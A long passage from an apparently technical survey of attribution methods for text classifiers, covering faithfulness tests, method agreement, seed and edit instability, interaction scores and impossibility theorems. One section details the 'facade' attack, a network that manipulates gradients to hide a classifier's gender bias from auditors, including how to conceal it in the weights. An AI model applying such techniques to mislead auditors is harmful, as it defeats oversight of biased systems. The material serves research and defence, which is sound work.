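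The ranking can be useful even when the shares are poor. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts for Qwen3-14B. When they removed half of the tokens, accuracy was 79.6% with the gradient norm and 45.5% with a baseline that scores all tokens equally. When they removed 90%, accuracy was 41.0% with the gradient norm, 3.6% with the baseline, and 65.1% with their own method. For long texts, it seems safer to use the gradient norm to decide what to ignore than to state what percentage of the answer a passage accounts for.

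### Agreement between methods

When no correct answer is available, people may trust a word because several methods highlight it. Some researchers have also judged new explanation methods by how well they agree with established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested this practice on five datasets in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*.

The table shows the average agreement between methods for DistilBERT sentiment classifiers, measured with Kendall's τ. This is the share of token pairs in a text that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

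| Methods compared | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.14 |

DeepLIFT scores tokens by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input. A τ of 0.05 means that two methods order about 53% of token pairs the same way, barely more than chance. The two pairs of methods that agree most are also the most closely related, since Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. Their agreement could simply reflect this shared design. Agreement was generally higher for an LSTM-based classifier.

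Low values of τ can overstate the disagreement that a user would notice. The measure gives a swap between the 150th and 151st tokens as much weight as a swap between the first and second, and a long review contains many unimportant tokens whose order is mostly noise. But according to Neely and colleagues, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues also found considerable disagreement between methods about the top features in text, images and tables, which practitioners described as a constant frustration.

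Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different quantities, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do. They may also agree because they share an approximation or a preference for certain positions, so agreement doesn't show that they are right. Neely (2021) writes in *Order in the Court* that comparing rankings is an objective test only when the true ranking is available.

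Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition about the task. That would help find plausible explanations but can't show which ones are faithful.

A more recent paper, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), compared how well attribution methods agree with each other and with measured effects. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. They then scored these features, instead of tokens, with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect when the researchers changed each feature. The scores also did not reliably predict the direction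 of the effect.

The scores explained the small classifier, but the test measured effects on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", so the scores could be faithful to the classifier and still fail the test. Even so, agreement among the three methods was a poor guide to the effects in GPT-2.

Kamp and colleagues found that, in all six combinations of model and random-label dataset, the method whose position preferences differed most from the others' also had the strongest preferences. This is a reason to examine an outlier more closely, although the majority could still be wrong.

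### Language models used as classifiers

Most of the classifiers described so far are small models fine-tuned for one task. Many people now classify texts by prompting a much larger language model instead. The target output is then usually the logit or probability of a label word such as "positive".

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested eight attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It used a softer form of the deletion test that Zhao and Shan introduced with ReAGent. This version keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Sufficiency measures how well this preserves the output, so higher is better here. Comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be replaced.

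Huang and Chan noticed that the original version rewards methods with high average scores. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words and the gradient-based methods kept about 20, so random scores had a better sufficiency result (0.132 compared with about 0.09). Raising all of a method's scores to a power corrects this, with the power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.42.

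After this correction, the gradient-based methods beat random scores on sufficiency for both models and all five datasets. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores beat the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT for both models on film-review sentences. For one model, random scores got 0.466, higher than all eight methods, including the one that Huang and Chan propose.

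This may partly be a flaw in the test. It compares the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary, so the result also reflects disruption unrelated to sentiment. Zeroed embeddings might disrupt a language model wherever they are in a short sentence.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) also tested Llama-3.1-8B in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, but they replaced a fixed number of tokens with zeros and tracked only the probability of the correct answer. Their total score is the result when the top tokens are kept minus the result when they are removed, so higher is better.

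| Method | Film reviews | Question answering | Completing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.49 | 1.75 | 8.56 |
| Gradient | 0.06 | −3.27 | 10.80 |
| Gradient times input | 1.69 | 29.15 | 8.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.12 | 61.61 | 14.57 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 30.17 | 74.78 | 28.09 |

Jantsch and colleagues developed the last method themselves. On film reviews, the gradient did worse than random scores, and gradient times input was barely better. They suggest that sentiment is harder to trace because it is spread over many tokens, while the answer to a question is often in one short passage.

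A third comparison tests whether attribution scores match another model's judgment of which words matter, rather than what the classifier uses. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) fine-tuned three language models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify sentiment, hateful posts and fake news. They had GPT-4.1 rank the words in each text by their importance to the label, and used these rankings as the "ground truth" for attribution scores. Their own method matched the rankings better than integrated gradients and SHAP did.

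GPT-4.1 couldn't see inside the classifiers, so this tests plausibility. The researchers compared its rankings with those of two human annotators and found similar levels of agreement, which supports this interpretation. If a classifier had learned a shortcut, a method that revealed it would have scored lower.

For both small and large classifiers, the best method depends on the model and the task, and some scores tend to fall on punctuation and function words. The recommendation to use the gradient norm for BERT may not apply to large classifiers. The gradient norm identified almost every planted cue in BERT, but the plain gradient was no better than random on film reviews with Llama. Both the model and the test differed between these results, so it is unclear which explains the difference.

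Repeating the planted-cue test on a prompted language model would help answer this. A developer could add a rule to the prompt, such as that any review containing a certain made-up word is negative, and insert that word into both positive and negative reviews. If the model follows the rule almost every time, and its labels don't depend on the word when the rule is absent, the made-up word should rank near the top of the words in the review. The developer could then try several attribution methods on the model and prompt format they plan to use.

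## How explanations change while predictions stay the same

Another way to test attribution scores is to change a classifier's weights, a few words of the text, or something similar while keeping the predictions almost the same. In many such experiments, the words with the highest scores change even though the labels do not. Sometimes this shows that an explanation is wrong, but both explanations can be right if two classifiers reach the same label in different ways.

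### A second network that controls the gradient

Wang and colleagues built classifiers with deliberately misleading gradients:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary BERT classifier for the task.
2. Train a smaller network, the facade, to have large gradients on chosen words and to give all classes nearly equal probability.
3. Add the outputs of the two networks.

The facade's training loss is

loss = −1000 × (share of attribution on the chosen words) − (entropy of the outputs).

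A token's share is the absolute value of its gradient times input, divided by the sum of these values over the text. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so the second term keeps the facade from favouring any label.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the merged classifier's gradient is the sum of the two networks' gradients. The facade barely changes the differences between the logits, so the original classifier still determines the label. But a function with tiny values can have steep slopes. Suppose we add 0.01 × sin(1000u) to the example classifier's logit z, where u is the first number in the last word's embedding. This term never moves z by more than 0.01, so it can't change a label unless z was already within 0.01 of 0. In "not good film", however, the term's slope is 10, which changes the gradient for "film" from (−1, −4) to (9, −4) and raises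 its norm from 4.12 to 9.85. "Film" now has the highest gradient norm, although it still contributes nothing to the label.

On film-review sentences, the merged classifier made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. One facade targeted the first word and another targeted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). Each cell in the table shows how often the top-scoring token was the first word, then how often it was a stop word.

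| Method | Original classifier | Merged classifier | Merged, with original also retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3% / 13.9% | 99.5% / 97.2% | 99.7% / 97.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% / 12.5% | 98.3% / 95.5% | 98.9% / 96.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% / 10.0% | 2.8% / 10.0% | 47.8% / 46.7% |

"Gradient" here means the absolute value of gradient times input. For the last column, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients, which made it easier for the facade's gradients to dominate. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original 92.7% throughout.

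Integrated gradients add up slopes along a whole path, which explains their resistance better than implementation invariance does. Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance to implementation invariance, but ordinary gradients have that property too. In the modified example, the rises and falls of the sine cancel along the path, so the exact integral gives the extra term at most 0.01 of credit. SmoothGrad would also average out such a rapid wave, given enough noise. It failed against the trained facade, so the facade's slopes must have persisted over the distance that the noise covered.

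The attack was less effective on question answering. The first word of the question had the highest gradient score in 49.0% of cases, up from 0.5%. The stop-word version of the attack lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%.

### What the facade hides

HotFlip and input reduction also choose words by their gradients, so the facade changes which words they choose. With the first-word facade, HotFlip typically used its first swap on the first word, which didn't change the label. As a result, 31.4% of sentiment labels took two swaps to change, about the same share that had taken only one with the original classifier. With the stop-word facade, HotFlip tried the stop words before the words that mattered. After the extra retraining, changing a sentiment label took 6.6 swaps on average.

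Input reduction with the stop-word facade left fragments in which 61.5% of the tokens were stop words, compared with 21.7% for the original. The share of fragments containing only stop words rose from 4.8% to 28.3%.

The most worrying test used a classifier that labels short biographies as surgeon or physician. Wang and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the classifier to rely on gender. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" had gradient scores 15% above the average token before the merger and 56% below it afterwards. Integrated gradients still revealed the bias, scoring pronouns 43% above average before the merger and 54% above afterwards. The facade came from the sentiment task, so a developer could reuse one facade to disguise several classifiers.

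This attack requires access to the classifier's weights, so the likely attacker is a developer who wants to mislead an outside auditor, rather than someone who only submits texts. The merged network is the same size as the standard BERT-large and runs on the same code. Large blocks of zeros in its weight matrices could reveal the manipulation, but the developer can hide them by shuffling the rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros. An auditor could try to remove the facade by fine-tuning the classifier, but that would also change the classifier, so a new explanation wouldn't prove that the old one was fraudulent.

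An auditor can avoid the problem by replacing "she" with "he" and running the merged classifier again. This should reveal almost the same bias as in the original classifier, because the facade has little effect on the outputs.

### Training again with a different random seed

Explanations can also change without any attempt to deceive. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. Across four datasets and four pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, the two classifiers in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of test predictions.

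The overlap between two classifiers is the number of tokens that appear in both of their top-scoring 25% lists, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists combined. This comparison used only texts where both classifiers predicted the same label. Another comparison paired a trained classifier with an "untrained" one, which kept the same pretrained layers but had random final layers. The table shows averages over all 16 combinations.

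| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients, with norm | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.68 means that the lists typically share about four-fifths of their tokens, but they can differ much more on individual texts. For a positive sentence that calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", the two six-token lists shared only "at" and "yarn".

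The second column is more troubling for the gradient norm, because the tokens it ranked highest overlapped as much with those of an untrained classifier as with those of another trained one. The design may partly explain this, since the untrained classifier has exactly the same lower layers as the trained one, while fine-tuning could change the last two of these layers differently in the second trained classifier. Even so, much of what the gradient norm highlighted seems to come from pretraining rather than the task. Kernel SHAP distinguished the trained and untrained classifiers far better.

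Zafar and colleagues also found that the scores passed a deletion test on untrained classifiers. For an untrained BERT classifier on film-review sentences, deleting tokens in SHAP order changed the label after 26% of the tokens, compared with 49% in random order. A good deletion result is therefore no evidence that a classifier has learned anything sensible. SHAP isn't at fault, since even an untrained network computes an output.

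Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) used many more seeds in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They fine-tuned the French model CamemBERT 200 times to distinguish news from opinion articles, changing only the starting values of the final layers, the order of the training texts and the neurons that were temporarily switched off during training. The 100 most accurate classifiers had accuracies between 95.4% and 96.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

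They then explained two news texts with relevance propagation. The correlation between the 100 classifiers' explanations was only 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other. In another example, the explanations from two seeds emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while those from a third emphasised political actors such as the government and the European Union. A reader would draw quite different conclusions from them about what marks an article as news.

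The instability depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) also trained 200 classifiers per task. In one task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. The explanations were almost identical across seeds and highlighted the name. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the average correlation between one explanation and the mean of the others fell to around 0.7 for that class. This measure gives higher values than the average correlation between pairs of explanations. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, each explanation would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the mean of many others.

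Explanations were also more stable for sorting physics and mathematics abstracts, where accuracy was 99.8%, than for the news and opinion task. The abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but they are also shorter and in English, so the experiment doesn't show why their explanations were more stable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general argument for why rankings change. When two features carry the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. A ranking that always puts one feature above the other therefore can't be both faithful to each model and stable across models. In a preliminary test on film-review sentences, which ranked tokens by attention rather than gradients, 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order across five training seeds.

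### Small edits to the text

An attacker who can't change the model's weights can still change the text. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced words with near-synonyms, one at a time, starting with the words that mattered most when deleted. From the edits that left the label unchanged, they chose the one that changed the attribution scores most. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores before and after editing, for DistilBERT on film-review sentences. The first number in each cell is for the chosen edits, and the second is for random edits that met the same conditions.

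| Words changed | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.79 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.65 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 / 0.47 | 0.23 / 0.46 |

At the smallest edit size, more than half of the drop from a perfect correlation also occurred with random edits. Ordinary rewording therefore also affects the scores, although LIME's correlations would be lower even for an unchanged text because it samples randomly.

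A classifier's confidence can change even when its predicted label doesn't. DistilBERT's average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four words were changed, which could explain some of the change in scores. But RoBERTa's confidence stayed at 0.98, and the correlation between its integrated gradients scores before and after the smallest chosen edits was still only 0.64. For a BERT classifier with adversarial training, the correlation was 0.53. Sinha and colleagues compared this classifier with DistilBERT and RoBERTa, not with a BERT classifier trained normally, so it is unclear whether adversarial training made its explanations more or less stable.

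In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) found explanations similarly fragile across five datasets and six types of network. Their attack needs only the classifier's outputs and explanations. Edits designed for one classifier also worked on others, though less well. Even a fixed list of replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "film", changed the attribution scores without access to the classifier.

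Some of these "synonym" edits change the meaning of the text. In a news item about Romania offering a military base, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton" and made two smaller changes. The correlation between the scores fell to −0.07, but some change in the explanation is reasonable because the edited text is about a different politician.

To account for this, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) divides the change in scores by the change in the text. It also uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" reduced the correlation to −0.05, while the confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. The ratio was 30, compared with 1.1 for the older attack's suggestion, "newspaper the delete key". However, correlations are unreliable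 for such short texts.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one mathematical cause. A ReLU network computes a function made of many flat pieces. A small step from one piece to the next barely changes the output but can abruptly change the gradient. For example, the saturated function used earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), outputs 0.99 at x = 0.99 and 1 at x = 1.01, but its gradient drops from 1 to 0.

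### Whether both explanations could be right

Jacovi and Goldberg identify a questionable assumption behind many of these comparisons, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an attribution method that explains the two models differently must be unfaithful. But when a review calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", one classifier could rely on the first word and another on the second. Both would predict "positive", and a faithful explanation would highlight a different word for each.

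This reply answers the experiments with random seeds well. Zafar and colleagues' classifiers agreed on most complete texts, but they may have responded differently when words were missing. SHAP uses only outputs, so two classifiers that responded identically to every altered text would get the same scores apart from sampling error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates sampling error from differences between classifiers. Running SHAP several times on one classifier would show how much of the disagreement is sampling error, and the rest would reflect differences between the classifiers. The "John" and "James" experiment also supports the reply, because explanations agreed closely when the classifiers had only one word to rely on.

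The reply doesn't justify the gradient explanations in the facade experiment, because Wang and colleagues built the merged classifier and know where its labels come from. On its own, the first-word facade classified 48.5% of the film-review sentences correctly, no better than guessing. The gradients accurately measure sensitivity, since a tiny change to the first word's embedding would have a large effect, but they are wrong as an account of which words produced the label.

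The experiments with edited texts use a single classifier, so a difference between models can't explain the result, but the classifier may process "hit" differently from "press". Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the classifier's instability from the explanation method's. Adding noise to the embeddings changed the rankings from LIME and two Shapley methods, while adding noise to the output probabilities barely changed them. They conclude that the classifier is probably the main source of the instability.

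That conclusion needs more support. If every altered copy of a text gets the same output noise, the noise only shifts and rescales the probabilities, so it can't reorder the words as long as the scale stays positive. The test also doesn't cover gradients, which don't depend on output probabilities from altered texts. A more direct check would be to delete each word from both versions of the text and see whether the measured effects change along with the attribution scores.

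Even when each explanation is correct for its own classifier, the choice of classifier may be arbitrary. Bogaert and colleagues give the example of an automated legal judgment. If a hundred equally accurate classifiers reach the same verdict for different reasons, giving the defendant one of those explanations is partly arbitrary. They recommend describing the whole distribution of explanations.

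### Defences

Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. Adding LIME or SHAP would expose their facade, since neither uses gradients. But a developer could anticipate this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes earlier work that trained a model to discriminate on real data but appear unbiased under LIME and Kernel SHAP. The suggested remedy is to test only realistic inputs. For text, this favours replacing words naturally, such as "she" with "he", over leaving many gaps.

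*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends smoothing the scores so that small changes in the input can't cause large jumps. SmoothGrad approximates this and may help with accidental fluctuations, but the facade results show that it is not enough to stop a developer from deliberately manipulating the scores.

Training several copies of a classifier can reveal which words matter regardless of the seed. Real texts occupy only a small part of the space of possible embeddings. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) prove that, in a simplified network, gradients pointing out of this region are almost uncorrelated between two networks with different starting values. Their method therefore discards words with very large gradient norms and keeps those whose gradients point along similar lines across the copies. In a negative film review, it selected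 phrases such as "poor story", while the plain gradient norm selected neutral words. This example shows plausibility more than faithfulness. An auditor needs the training data or something similar to use the method, and it may hide a quirk that only the deployed classifier has.

Madsen and colleagues change the model instead. Every training run of their language model uses the same list of concepts, the same baseline for absent information and the same way of adding up contributions. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but the runs can still produce different weights and scores.

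A more modest approach checks only the highlighted words, not their scores. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) starts with the highlighted words, adds up to r of the others at random, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. In "not good film", highlighting "not" and "good" gives a stability of 1 for r = 1, because adding "film" doesn't change the label. Highlighting only "good" gives 2/3, because the label stays the same when "film" or nothing is added but changes when "not" is added. High stability means that the prediction usually stays the same as other words are added, but it doesn't guarantee that another seed or a reworded text would produce the same highlights.

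## What a score per word cannot express

Even if every attribution score were exact, with no error from sampling or linear approximation, one number per word would leave out much of how the classifier made its decision.

### Words that work together

In the example classifier, an empty text has a logit of 0, "good" has 2, "not" has 0 and "not good" has −2. To match the first three outputs, "good" must score 2 and "not" must score 0. Those scores predict 2 for "not good", which is 4 too high. Other scores can shift some of this error to the other texts but cannot remove it. Even the equally weighted LIME regression, which minimises the squared error, is wrong by 1 on every text.

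The missing term is

f(not good) − f(good) − f(not) + f(empty) = −2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −4.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, measure the interaction between two features, such as words, by how much the effect of adding one depends on whether the other is present. They argue that negation should appear as an interaction in a sentiment classifier, and that a network without one needs fixing.

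The natural remedy is to give the interaction its own score. The Shapley-Taylor interaction index, when set to cover pairs, scores each word by the change it makes to an empty text, and each pair by its interaction, averaged over all the orders in which the words could be added. For "not good film", "good" gets 2, the pair "not" and "good" gets −4, and everything else gets 0. These scores add up to −2, the logit for the full text. Adding only the scores for the words and pairs that remain gives the correct logit for every shorter version.

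Some texts need terms for groups larger than pairs. Suppose an improved classifier handled double negation correctly and gave "not not good" a logit of 2. "Good" contributes 2 on its own and each pair of "not" and "good" contributes −4, so the three words need a joint term of +8. An index limited to pairs has to split the 8 equally among the three pairs. Each pair of "not" and "good" then gets −1.33, and the two "not"s get +2.67 together, although they have no effect without "good". Allowing larger groups fixes this but makes the explanation longer. Even a text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs, and one of 200 tokens has 19,900.

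Exact computation takes exponential time, so in their experiments Dhamdhere and colleagues first select the words with high Shapley values or integrated gradients, then compute interactions only among those. This shortcut can miss interactions involving words with low individual scores. Both methods give "good" a score of 0 in "not good film", so the selection could drop "good" and miss the −4 interaction.

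*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) splits a text into smaller and smaller spans and computes how strongly the two parts of each split interact. To limit computation, it considers only a few neighbouring spans as context, assuming that words interact mostly with their neighbours. This assumption is reasonable for "not good", but less so for a question and an answer several paragraphs apart.

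Interaction scores on real classifiers are only partly interpretable. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) found sensible groups of words, such as "regret" with "not extreme enough", which was strongly negative. In *Explaining Explanations* (2020), "beautifully observed" had a strong positive interaction, but "a good" had a negative one. The paper suggests that such results may reflect gaps in the training data or effects involving more than two words.

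A score for a whole phrase is simpler, but it does not measure interaction between the words. "Not good" and "bad film" both have a logit of −2, but only the first involves an interaction. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) criticizes several phrase-scoring methods for text for this reason.

### Order, overlap, style and absence

Some decisions depend on properties that no single word has.

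A score per word cannot express word order. In the planted-cue tests, one cue was a pair of tokens whose order determined the label. A perfect highlight colours both tokens, whichever comes first. An interaction score would show that the tokens matter together, but someone would still have to swap them to find out that their order matters.

A classifier that detects duplicate questions may check whether both mention the same city, but highlighting "Paris" in each question does not show that the match mattered. Scores for pairs of tokens can show this. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) describes a method that computes integrated gradients for the attention links between tokens and sums them for each pair. It also warns that another method for scoring interactions can produce nonsensical inputs when applied to question answering.

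Suppose a classifier relies on one feature of style, length, and labels any review of more than 100 words "genuine". Deleting one word from a 150-word review doesn't change the label, so every leave-one-out score is 0. Shapley values give each word an equal share of 1/150. Both sets of scores are correct, but a user can't learn from either that the classifier is counting words.

A highlight that looks normal can also carry stylistic information. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, using models that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. They trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from text length and the number of punctuation marks and capital letters. For one model on IMDB reviews, it guessed correctly 57.8% of the time when these features came from the selected words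 and 51.2% when they came from the full text. This does not prove that the model used those features, but a reader looking at the selected words would not think to check whether it did.

**Absence.** "Good film" gets a positive label partly because it doesn't contain "not". Inserting "not" would move the logit from 2 to −2, but the text has no word to assign this effect to. HotFlip can cover this case because it also estimates the effects of words that are not in the text. But a text lacks nearly the whole vocabulary, and only a few of the missing words are worth mentioning.

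### The same highlights from different rules

A highlight shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not what it did with it. Compare the example classifier with a simpler one that ignores negation and uses z = s:

| | z = s(1 − 2n) | z = s |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores for "good", "film" | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Shapley values | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
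| Logit for "not good film" | −2 | 2 |

On "good film", four methods give identical scores for the two classifiers, so the two look the same under any threshold or colour scheme. Yet the classifiers disagree when "not" is added. The gradient norm differs, at 4.12 for the first classifier and 1 for the second, but within each classifier it is the same for both words, so normalisation removes the difference.

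In their survey, Madsen and colleagues write that an explanation that has to point to specific tokens can't express an abstract idea the way a written sentence can. They add that more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less accurately.

Counterfactual texts are a better answer, because "not good film" is enough to tell the two classifiers apart. They also suit the way people ask for explanations. McAleese and Keane cite research showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. But the alternative has to be clear. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, "he was thirsty" explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea.

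However, each counterfactual tests only one input. An automatic search on "good film" might stop at "bad film", which has a logit of −2 under both rules. Someone must already suspect that negation matters to choose an edit that tests it. Even then, a classifier that handles "not" correctly but ignores "never" would pass a test that uses only "not".

Anchors, another method in the survey, comes closer to giving a rule. It searches for a short list of words that usually keeps the label the same when the rest of the text changes, favoring lists that apply to many texts. It builds each list one word at a time because searching all possible lists is infeasible. For "good film", one candidate list is just "good", and the other word can be any of the four in the vocabulary with equal probability. The label stays positive in two of four cases for the example classifier and in three of four for the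 simpler one. The method distinguishes the two classifiers here, but only because the altered texts include "not".

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (journal version 2024). They consider a user who sees only the attribution scores and has to decide how the output behaves when one feature moves slightly from its current value while the others stay fixed, for example whether the output rises or falls.

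The main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
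- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. If a rule labels each rising model correctly with a probability of at least 70%, it labels some falling models correctly with a probability of at most 30%. Someone who ignored the scores and answered "rising" 70% of the time would do just as well.

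For example, suppose a model has one feature, x, and its output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the current value x = 1. Completeness requires the score to be 1, whether the output is rising steadily at x = 1, levelled off earlier, or reached 2 at x = 0.5 and is now falling. The score depends only on the total change from the baseline, so it doesn't show how the output would change if x increased further.

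This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean every SHAP score is useless. The paper also considers the average case. In a simple family of one-feature models with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the output between 25% and 50% of the time. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

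The theorem does not cover those three methods. The gradient always gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes, but it can fail for larger ones. Integrated gradients can also fall outside the theorem if a model breaks completeness. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found such a failure in a language model that routes each token through a few of many subnetworks. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by a median of 47%. Falling outside the theorem in this way does not guarantee that the scores are informative.

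None of the experiments used text, and the theorem's proof assumes continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs with enough possible values. Users of text classifiers also often ask what happens when a word is deleted. If the baseline represents the deleted word, it falls within the range of inputs the question covers, and the theorem as stated no longer applies. Even then, complete scores can give the wrong answer about deletion, as when "good" gets a score of 0 in "not good film".

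Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then answer it by running the model on altered inputs. They estimate how many runs this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. A user needs about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change to ten features can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives only five runs for a single feature, so most of the runs are needed to test combinations of features.

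Answering a specific question about a text can take very little computation. Checking whether replacing "she" with "he" changes the label takes two runs of the classifier, and testing every combination of ten deletable words takes 1,024. Direct testing can't help a user who doesn't yet know what to ask, but a quick set of scores can suggest candidates to test.

### Highlights read as reasons

People tend to read more into a highlight than the scores support. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the causes of a decision from the intentions people attribute to whoever made it. An attribution method addresses at most the causes. A reader who sees highlighted words may still imagine that the classifier summarised the text and then judged the summary, or that it decided first and then collected evidence.

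The table applies some possible readings of a highlight to the case where integrated gradients highlight only "not" in "not good film". The first three readings come from a list by Jacovi and Goldberg.

| What a reader might conclude | What the example classifier does |
|---|---|
| "Not" supports the negative label | True: without it, z rises from −2 to 2 |
| "Not" is sufficient for the label | False: on its own it has z = 0 |
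| "Not" is all that mattered | False: without "good", z rises to 0 |
| "Not" is a negative word | False: "not bad film" has z = 2 |

Their most troubling example is an invented review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A model labels the review negative because of the word "Iran". It has learned to highlight the words that people would choose as reasons, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The part of the model that makes the final prediction receives only that word, which makes the highlight faithful by the usual definition. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the label, and a reader who relied on the highlight would mistake prejudice for an innocent error.

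Their remedy is to have the classifier label the full text first. A second component then selects words, and the classifier must assign the same label to those words alone. In "not good film", this rules out "not" alone and accepts "not good". A highlight then means that the selected words are enough for the classifier to assign that label.

This requires a classifier that can handle incomplete texts, so Jacovi and Goldberg also train theirs on randomly masked ones. Many selections may pass the check, including some that make no sense. For example, the single word "did" would have passed for the question about Tesla in the input-reduction experiments. The check also doesn't show which rule the classifier applied to the selected words.

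### Stating the question in advance

Nguyen proposes that every set of scores should come with an "attribution contract" that specifies five things:

1. the number being explained, such as a logit or a probability
2. what stays fixed during the calculation
3. the output being explained
4. the process that produces the output
5. which features can receive a score.

Most of this is simple for an ordinary classifier, because it goes from text to label in a single pass, nothing stays fixed, and every input token can receive a score. The choice of output number to explain still matters. In the language model that Nguyen tested on 120 questions, the prompt-token rankings for the logit, the probability and the log probability correlated with each other at only 0.47 to 0.62.

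The other entries matter when a language model writes several words before its answer, because those words become part of its input. In the same test, the generated words received 29% of the total score and the question received 25%, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. The same issue arises when a model writes out its reasoning before labelling a review.

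A deletion test should alter only the features that the attribution method can score, and it should measure the same output that the scores are meant to explain. This takes little effort and would settle some disputes between methods that score different features or explain different outputs.

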